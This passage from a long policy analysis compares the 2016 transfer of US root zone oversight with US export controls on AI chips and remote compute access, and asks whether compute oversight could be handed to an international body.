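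The claim that industry inherited the state's power is too simple. Nobody inherited NTIA's power to approve root zone changes. The power to dismiss the operator passed to groups that include engineers, address registries and users as well as domain companies. Industry's clearest gain, the higher price of .com, came from an amendment the Commerce Department signed in 2018. Putting governments in charge would also have excluded more people. During the final UN negotiations in 2025, non-governmental participants could not sit in the room, even as silent observers.

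### Objections met, reduced and moved

The handover answered the objection that states had unequal standing, but only for the root zone procedure. States are still not equal in every respect, because ICANN is based in the United States and only the United States can legislate there. Governments that wanted states to have a leading role gained nothing, as NTIA had intended when it ruled out an intergovernmental successor.

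The fear of being cut off has diminished. To disable a country's domain, the United States would now need a new law, a court order or a sanctions decision. A law would be hard to pass, and the appeals court's ruling on .ir makes a court order less likely. Sanctions remain a reasonable concern for governments on bad terms with Washington, particularly since the executive branch decides whether to grant a licence and foreigners can do little to influence that decision.

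The complaint about accountability is now mostly about the community that users rely on instead of NTIA. NTIA does not answer to users outside the United States, but many of them cannot afford to join the community, which has also been slow to challenge the board. The distrust that followed the surveillance disclosures now concerns American courts and the Treasury, which users still have to trust to leave the root zone alone.

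## How the United States controls access to AI compute

The United States controls access to AI compute mainly through export controls. AI compute means the advanced chips, servers and data centres used to train and run the most capable AI models. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries or users, or be put to certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like NTIA belongs to the Department of Commerce, writes the rules and issues the licences. Unlike NTIA, which never refused a change to the root zone, BIS regularly refuses licences. It does so under powers that Congress gave the executive in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

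The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips and has them made in Taiwan. Many go straight from Asian factories to Asian data centres without passing through American ports, so BIS relies on rules that apply to American technology wherever it goes.

### From a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a new data centre. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, another company builds them into servers, and the servers go to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to the chips at each stage.

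1. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, defined largely by technical performance. One entry covers advanced chips and another covers computers that contain them. The H100 is far above the limit, so both the chips and the servers are on the list.
2. The foreign direct product rule brings the chips under US law. It covers listed items made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from it. TSMC uses American design software and American machines, as other makers of advanced chips do.
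3. The destination, the customer and the intended use determine whether a shipment needs a licence. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips for Malaysia have needed one unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is based in the United States. This buyer is Malaysian, so the supplier must apply to BIS before shipping.
4. BIS can refuse, or grant the licence with conditions. The chips also stay under US law after installation. If the Malaysian company later decides to rent most of them to a Chinese company, it needs a further licence.

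The fourth step is new. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the November rule, the obligation falls on whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. BIS also limited the exemption from US export law that often covers foreign products with only a small share of American content. A seller cannot use it after learning that the chips are meant for a prohibited use.

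American officials cannot search a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's cooperation, so they enforce the rules largely by threatening to cut off future supplies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the new limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS can also add a foreign company to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it American technology without a licence. These threats would matter much less to a company that already had all the chips it wanted.

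BIS also regulates chips that Nvidia did not design. A Chinese company could use a front company in Singapore to send an AI chip design to a factory in Taiwan. To prevent this, BIS requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gave factories fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country subject to licence requirements.

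### How many chips are too many

The limit on serving Chinese companies is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in running a neural network. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed they advertise. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

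Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest version of the H100 with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,832). The Malaysian company could rent 700 of its 1,000 chips to a Chinese company, a total of 11.1 million, without a further licence under this part of the rule. Renting out all 1,000 would bring the total to 15.8 million and require one. It could not avoid this by splitting the chips among several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one.

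This is a low limit for companies that train leading models. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 21 times the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 334 of them would exceed it.

TPP is a rough measure because it covers peak speed but not memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it considerably better at running large models. TPP also measures capacity rather than work done, so a chip's TPP is the same whether a customer rents the chip for a day or a year.

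Recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt. This spares a large and mostly harmless business. But the same chips can also train a language model, so a data centre operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customers run.

### The other countries that chips depend on

Making AI chips requires American tools, but also hard-to-replace parts, machines and services from companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The governments of those countries have followed US policy to different degrees.

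| Supplier | What its companies provide | How far it follows US controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's | TSMC complies with the foreign direct product rule; in 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own control list |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns | Has not let ASML sell those machines to China, and has required licences for some older ones since 2023 |
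| Japan | Chipmaking machines and specialised chemicals | Has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Its companies must follow US rules, which have restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024 |

The Dutch and Japanese controls are national laws, though both governments adopted them after American pressure. In December 2024 BIS rewarded countries that had similar controls by exempting them from a new foreign direct product rule on chipmaking equipment. The exemption covered Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea.

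Some senators have proposed compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. A draft amendment to a House bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), describes the lead in advanced chips as an advantage that the United States and its allies share.

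Legally, the United States alone controls this access, because BIS decides who may buy an Nvidia chip and the Dutch government has no say. In practice, that control depends on the supplier countries' cooperation. The Netherlands could disrupt advanced chip production for everyone, including Americans, by stopping ASML from servicing its machines. But none of the four supplier countries could make an AI chip alone, and their companies earn much of their money from American customers and rely on American parts.

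### Five changes in less than two years

BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. From January 2025, it changed its policy repeatedly.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Eighteen close partners were largely exempt. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although companies could avoid this limit by meeting security conditions. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January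 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next eighteen months there was no full replacement, and companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied. One resulting gap helped Chinese companies with subsidiaries abroad, because those subsidiaries may have been able to buy chips that their parent companies could not.

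In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau would review applications to export the H200 and less advanced chips case by case instead of presuming denial, provided the chips were already on sale in the United States and other conditions were met. More powerful chips stayed off limits.

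On 31 May 2026, BIS tightened the rules again by announcing that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China even if they operated elsewhere. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had reached such companies in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

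Chinese companies could still rent chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought for a data centre in Shanghai.

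The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed much of this gap by introducing the 12 million TPP limit. The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to customers from China, Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and restored older ones for several other groups of countries.

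The United States formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It therefore stopped requiring a licence for nearly every country but still treats the chips as subject to its law nearly everywhere. A German company can buy H100s for a German data centre without a licence, but it may need one to rent 800 of them to a company from Beijing.

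These changes were hard to plan around. The Diffusion Rule would have put Malaysia under a national ceiling in 2025. The government then dropped the ceiling and in November 2026 required licences that BIS can grant or refuse case by case. A Malaysian company that built a data centre in the summer of 2026 could not have known which chips it could buy by the end of the year.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the November rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (A presidential order now requires the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign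 Relations had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained days earlier that the Commerce Department was late to restrict a company suspected of diverting chips. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Licensing decisions evidently depend on the state of diplomacy as well as on technical assessments of risk.

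### The order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government applied the same kind of power to AI models. It barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and later lifted the order.

Such an order can take effect much faster than a chip control because customers normally use Anthropic's models over the internet, and the company can end their access at once. Chips already installed in Malaysia keep running after BIS changes its rules. A foreign company that avoids the chip controls by renting an American model therefore depends on the US government more directly than one that owns its chips. Lifting the order restored access, but a later government could issue a similar one. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's list entry for model weights, so BIS no longer has a separate category for them.

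### The security case

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule by what an adversary could do with enough computing power. It argues that large numbers of advanced chips can train and run models that help with military and intelligence work, and it gives several examples:

- developing weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons
- coordinated cyber-espionage and attacks on particular computer systems
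- stealing algorithms
- spreading disinformation as a weapon

On this view, the chips' location matters little, because a model trained in Malaysia can support the Chinese military just as well as one trained in Shanghai, and the company that trained it can copy it to China over the internet. BIS therefore calls the limit on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls", since a customer barred from buying the chips could otherwise rent them.

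The government also argues that chips reach China through third countries. Its main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Ang (2026) reported allegations that Megaspeed had passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials inspected its local subsidiary and found unused server racks with no chips, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

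Supporters in Congress add that the controls protect America's lead in AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The draft House amendment from June argues more broadly that AI is changing the balance of military power and that administrations of both parties have therefore supported strong controls.

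The argument about remote access is convincing if one accepts the controls on sales, because renting chips gives a company most of what it would get by buying them. The case for singling out the five countries is more mixed. Megaspeed's activities are decent evidence of a risk in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, but not in Brazil.

The government's own policy also fits the security case imperfectly. BIS describes computing power in Chinese hands as dangerous, yet in January it agreed to consider direct sales of H200s to China. A reasonable defense is that individual review lets officials approve harmless customers and stop dangerous ones, while the best chips remain banned. But this relies on officials being able to tell the two apart, and the same company may well serve both civilians and the army.

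Nvidia has long objected that the controls push Chinese customers towards domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which helps those companies catch up. This may be true in the long run, but unrestricted sales would not necessarily be safer in the next few years. Nvidia would also profit from those sales.

### How other governments responded

The five countries that the November rule singled out mostly asked for access to chips and did not challenge the United States' right to decide. In a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two Singaporean ministries said they took Singapore's "international reputation seriously" and did not condone companies that used their links with the country to get around other countries' export controls. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said she would work to ensure "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. By 18 November,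 Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

But Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*).

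Malaysia had already tried to prevent tighter American controls in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips. On 13 November 2026, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials "whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia have since been re-exported". BIS still included Malaysia on the list when it announced the new rule three days later.

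Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and promised closer checks on data centres. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she told CNBC. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect investment.

Brazil's government said little at first. It was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could do substantial damage, because the government was planning to buy a supercomputer and was using a programme called Redata to attract private data centres. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stressed that the rule lets Washington allow or block transactions by its own security criteria and is not a general embargo. The government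 may now need an American licence to buy a supercomputer, much as a Brazilian official needed an American signature in 2014 to move .br to a new operator, but this time BIS could well refuse.

China objected most strongly. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the measures "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the United States had stretched the concept of national security and was interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. China would take countermeasures, which the ministry did not specify, if Washington insisted on going its own way, according to the ministry's statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

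The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is accurate as a description, since the November rule can require a Malaysian company to ask Washington for permission before it rents Taiwanese-made chips to a Chinese customer. But China is poorly placed to object, because in October 2025 it announced similar rules for foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It later suspended those rules in a truce with the United States.

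American allies had objected more openly to the Diffusion Rule, which divided the European Union by capping chip sales to some members, such as Poland, and exempting others. In January 2025 the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The November rule gave EU members less reason to protest, since they can buy chips for their own use without a licence. Their data centres must still find out who ultimately owns their customers, and may have to ask BIS before serving some of them.

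## Whether the conditions that allowed the 2016 handover hold for AI compute

Most of the conditions that made the 2016 handover possible do not hold for AI compute. The United States benefited from giving up NTIA's largely procedural role, but many American politicians believe that BIS's power over chips protects a military and economic lead. We cannot tell from one successful handover whether each of its conditions was necessary, but we can use it to identify which obstacles would be new.

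### Checking procedure or deciding outcomes

NTIA checked whether ICANN had followed its own procedures, so ICANN and Verisign could keep using the same procedures after NTIA left. BIS has to judge who a customer is, what the chips are for and whether the sale would harm American security. Two competent officials could easily disagree about such a case. If BIS stopped making these judgments, someone else would have to make them.

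Recent policy on China shows how much freedom the US government has over chip exports. In April 2025 it announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the export limits. It reversed the ban a few months later, and in December it said it would also allow the much more powerful H200, with a 25 percent tariff going to the US Treasury. Khawam (2026) describes this in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* as a break with the old position that security controls are not negotiable.

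The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was even more discretionary. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the government published no criteria for it and at first made no exceptions for allies. Anthropic received the order by letter on 12 June. It could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

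Some of BIS's work resembles NTIA's, such as calculating a chip's TPP or checking where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. Another body could take over these tasks fairly easily, but other governments object to BIS's decisions rather than to these tasks.

### The Export Control Reform Act

NTIA's role depended on a contract that the executive could let expire. The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. Before then, presidents kept the export rules in force under an emergency powers law, and Congress passed the Act partly to create permanent authority, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*.

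Several provisions, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), would complicate a handover:

- The president "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction, for purposes that include preserving America's "qualitative military superiority".
- The president must rely on the Secretary of Commerce and other federal officials to exercise these powers. The Act does not list any outside body among them.
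- International organisations count as "foreign persons", so an American company might need a licence to send controlled technology to an international supervisor.
- The president must seek other governments' cooperation, but on controls consistent with American ones.

Under the Act, the executive decides which items to control and can create exceptions, so it could relax the chip rules considerably without Congress, as it did when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. But it would probably need a new law to give an international body binding power over licences.

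Congress has been moving the other way. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and several other countries. The government would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing sales of somewhat weaker chips, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the licence. Khawam notes that Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for 50 years, and that none of about 300 such resolutions has stopped a sale. The bill would therefore restrain the president mainly through the outright ban and publicity.

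In July, a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills, according to *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, which Rocco wrote for an advocacy group that supports them. One of the other two bills would require companies to track their chips abroad, and the second would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but Cooper and Burke (2026) were still using a committee version for the Senate in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

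Congress allowed NTIA's role to end in 2016 by not acting. The controls on chips stay in place unless Congress acts, so supporters of a handover would need majorities in both houses.

### A public file and scarce chips

Anyone can copy the root zone without depriving others of it, but a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is unavailable to a company in Texas. Woodward and Rogoyski report shortages of both AI chips and the memory they need. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it capped shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales. An earlier bill, which the Senate passed but Congress left out of the final defence law, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. A body that took over from BIS would face the same demands to put one country's buyers ahead of another's.

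The internet's institutions have struggled most when several parties wanted something only one could have. Two companies fought over .web for ten years, and a dispute with Cloud Innovation over 6.3 million IP addresses has brought AFRINIC, a regional registry, close to liquidation. These disputes suggest that even a well-run community would struggle to share out chips.

### What the United States would give up

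The United States gave up very little in the handover. American companies kept their markets, and the armed forces lost nothing. The Obama administration overcame domestic opposition partly by presenting an independent ICANN as a safeguard against governments that wanted a more direct role, according to Georgia Tech's account of Mueller's book.

With AI compute, the United States gains its advantage from the control itself. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China's shortage of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. A successor body that treated all states equally could not restrict China's access to chips more than any other country's, which would defeat the main purpose of the controls.

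Even the officials most willing to sell chips to China want to keep this power. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, argued that Chinese developers should use American chips because this preserves American leverage. His argument supports granting more licences, but the US would lose that leverage if someone else granted them.

The present administration also opposes international oversight on principle. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. In 2016 the United States handed its role to an organisation it had helped create, but it has no comparable successor in mind for compute. China is promoting a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, which the United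 States would be unlikely to accept in that role.

### Who could do the work

By 2016 ICANN had been processing root zone changes for well over a decade, and the 90-day parallel run showed that its system worked without NTIA. No outside body has similar experience with chip licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop banned customers from renting computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not provide these abilities. Chipmakers and cloud companies have much of the technical knowledge, but if they decided on licences, they would be ruling on their own sales.

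ICANN's experience would not help much either. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) divides AI into the same layers that scholars use for the internet. ICANN works in the internet's logical layer, which consists of software, protocols and standards. Chips and data centres belong to the physical infrastructure below it, and ICANN has never decided who may buy a router or build a data centre.

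### One government or several

Only NTIA approved changes to the root zone, so one government could end the arrangement. Belfield (2025) stresses in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the chip controls rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States. If BIS stopped issuing licences, ASML would still need Dutch permission to export some of its machines.

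This gives the four suppliers some bargaining power, which they could use to demand a say in American decisions. But it also means that more governments would have to agree to a handover. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found that states struggle to set up central institutions for a new technology when a few of them have much more at stake than the rest. Compute fits this description well, since the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading models.

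### The cost of a mistake

A wrong entry in the root zone could cut off a country's hospitals and banks, but everyone would notice, and Verisign could publish a corrected file within hours. Kleinwächter argues that governments could leave the internet's daily operation to technicians without high risk, as ICANN has shown since 2016, but that AI needs far more rules.

Mistakes with chips are harder to undo. BIS cannot easily recover chips from a foreign data centre, and by the time it discovers the error, the customer may have trained a model and copied it elsewhere. Wrongly refusing a licence also does damage, for instance when a country needs advanced models to defend its networks. But BIS can grant that licence later. A cautious government will therefore want to make the final decision on approvals.

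The size of the danger is still debatable, since many buyers run ordinary businesses and even the US government has been willing to consider allowing H200 sales to China.

### The power to leave

Root server operators and internet providers use ICANN's root zone by choice. If enough governments had lost patience with US oversight, they could have set up a rival root and ordered their providers to use it. The same domain name might then have led to different places in different countries, which would have hurt everyone, including American companies. Objectors could therefore use the threat of a rival root to put pressure on the United States.

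In a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld calls the single root "a unique technical chokepoint" and doubts that AI has an equivalent. Anyone can copy an open model, retrain it and run it independently, and he notes that existing open models can do a wide range of tasks on a consumer graphics card. This is true of small models, but the strongest ones need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of advanced hardware. Objectors could therefore stop using American models much more easily than American chips, because they would have to build substitutes for the chips.

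China is the furthest along. In March 2026 Khawam reported that Huawei's AI chips were still well behind Nvidia's in performance and volume. The January rule would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. China's government has nevertheless discouraged purchases of the H20 and reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Chinese chipmakers will meet demand at home and soon compete with American ones worldwide. That forecast is part of an argument against tighter controls, so the production estimate is better evidence of where China stands.

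Europe has mostly invested in data centres that use American chips. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Germany opened JUPITER, a supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia processors. These projects make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, but BIS still controls exports of the chips they need. The United Arab Emirates went further in accommodating Washington by accepting American conditions in exchange for access to chips.

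Woodward and Rogoyski think that small and middle powers can realistically control their data and run models on their own territory, but cannot keep up with the leaders in training them. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China.

Foreign substitutes would put pressure on Washington, but probably to lift controls instead of sharing them. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to assess whether comparable foreign goods have made a control ineffective. Encryption is a precedent. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions without handing them to an international body.

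### Why GPS stayed American

GPS is a closer precedent for compute than the root zone is. The US military built the satellite navigation system, and for years the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being cut off was enough to drive allies and rivals to build their own systems. Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's renewed GLONASS together cost tens of billions of dollars.

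The objection to US control of GPS was much the same as the objection to NTIA's role, that the whole world depended on something one government could withhold. GPS also met one of the conditions for a handover better than compute does, because any number of people can use the signal without weakening it. The United States still kept control. It had a military reason to, and its critics could build their own system without disrupting GPS. Phones can use several satellite systems at once, so Galileo gave users more satellites. NTIA's critics had no similar option, because a second root zone would have undermined the first.

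Chips resemble GPS on both points. They have military value, and a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips does not stop an American one from working. Foreign governments that dislike American control are therefore more likely to end up with their own supply than with a seat on a shared board. But developing that supply could take a long time. Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016, and advanced chips depend on a longer chain of foreign suppliers than satellites do.

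The rivalry over GPS coincided with some American restraint. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature it had used to degrade the civilian signal. So a government can give up one way of using a power and keep the others.

### Is ICANN a model for AI?

Most people who cite ICANN as a model for AI apply it to something other than chips. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, draws on eight principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that successfully manage shared resources such as fisheries. He finds several of them in ICANN, including clear boundaries between its constituencies, participation by the people its rules affect, and sanctions that rise from community pressure to removal of the board. He presents the 2016 handover as evidence that institutions can adapt and stay legitimate, and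 he applies Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents.

The case study describes ICANN's rules more than how they have been used. The Empowered Community has never removed a director, and the board has suspended several of the reviews that Harré counts as monitoring. A bigger problem with extending his argument to compute is that the United States does not regard advanced chips as a common resource, whereas Ostrom's fishing communities were managing something they already shared.

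A 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, makes a more modest proposal. It credits ICANN and the regional registries with managing names and addresses neutrally, and recommends similar registries for AI models and agents, along with an "IETF for AI". The comparison with ICANN fits better here, because an AI agent's identifier has to be unique, as a domain name does. The proposal would not change BIS's powers.

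The best-known recent exchange began in February 2026, when Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant who had taken part in internet governance, put a list of questions to CircleID's readers. In one, he noted that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI has no root. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and trustee of the Internet Society, replied in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, also on CircleID. He thinks ICANN grew out of unusually favourable circumstances, including a US government that wanted to give up control. People then aspired to "one world, one Internet", but he doubts that any sane person wants one AI. Most governments want more choice and see AI sovereignty as good.

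Sophia Bekele, who lost .africa despite winning her arbitration case, took Mok to be recommending ICANN as a model for AI and attacked him for it in CircleID. She argued that ICANN's mandate was too narrow for AI and that its arbitration left winners with nothing. In one example, a claimant won $235,000 in fees but still did not get the domains .inc, .llc and .llp. Mok replied that he had meant ICANN could not be a model. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called it a "potential model".

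After clearing this up, Mok and Bekele disagreed more about what AI governance lacks than about ICANN. Mok thinks it lacks the bottom-up participation that ICANN offered from the start, though imperfectly. Bekele wants a new institution that can examine misconduct and gives developing countries a part in writing the rules. Mok's reasons bear more directly on compute because they concern whether a handover could happen at all. Bekele's would matter after a handover, because a country that won a case over a refused licence would still need to receive the chips.

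Mueller, the historian of the handover, rejects the premise that AI is a single thing to govern. He regards it as a general function of networked computing, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *It's Just Distributed Computing*. This supports considering chips separately. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies, similarly recommends asking which functions AI governance needs before looking for the best institutional analogy.

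### Which differences are decisive

| Condition | Root zone in 2016 | AI compute in 2026 | Could it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of power | Checking procedure | Deciding who may buy | Only for routine cases |
| Legal basis | A contract that expired | A permanent statute | Yes, if Congress acts |
| What others want | A public file | Scarce chips | Partly, if supply catches up |
| Effect on the US | Lost a diplomatic burden | Would lose an advantage over China | Yes, if its interests change |
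| Successor | ICANN already did the work | No outside body does | Yes, with better verification |
| Holders of power | One government | The US and four supplier countries | They could act together |
| A mistake | Correctable within hours | Often irreversible | Partly, with more secure chips |
| Objectors' way out | A split internet | Substitutes that take years | Yes, gradually |

The two decisive differences are that BIS makes substantive decisions and that the United States would lose an advantage by giving them up. The statute is a serious obstacle, but Congress could amend it if most members came to believe a handover was in the country's interest.

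Better technology could remove some of the practical obstacles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure chips that could eventually let an international body verify that nobody was training a very large model without approval. The body would also have to monitor the relevant chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips. These measures would help a successor oversee AI compute, but governments would still have to agree on which training runs to approve.

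Competition could reduce the American advantage without leading to a handover. The root zone was still essential to everyone when the United States gave up its role. If Chinese chips became as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, Washington would lose less by giving up its licensing power, but a successor would also gain much less from it.

Joint oversight is a more promising prospect if governments face a shared danger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that major governments might coordinate after a serious AI incident, or to keep competition over AI from destabilising relations between them. The United States could then gain limits on what China does with the chips it makes itself, which export controls cannot provide.

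## What a handover of compute oversight could consist of

A handover of compute oversight could move some functions to an international body and leave others with national governments. BIS now sets the limits, decides license applications and punishes violations. An international body could fairly easily keep records and check declarations. It would find licensing much harder to take over, and it could enforce very little without help from the countries that make the chips.

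### Six functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international AI bodies might perform. One is controlling the inputs to dangerous technology, meaning models, computing power and data. The only international effort the paper lists under this function is export controls on semiconductors. For compute, it helps to divide the function into six narrower ones.

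| Function | Could it leave a single state's hands? | Who could hold it | What supplier states would still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Yes, with governments approving the number | A standards body | Stricter limits of their own |
| Keeping a register of chips and large data centres | Yes | A multistakeholder registry | The factories' production records |
| Verifying declarations | Yes, if states admit inspectors | An international inspectorate | Access to their own sites and chip designs |
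| Licensing | Mainly in routine cases | A supplier group or joint board | Whether their companies ship |
| Hearing appeals | Yes, on procedure | An arbitration panel | Whether to obey a ruling |
| Enforcing | Only to a group of supplier states | The suppliers acting together | New chips, spare parts and servicing |

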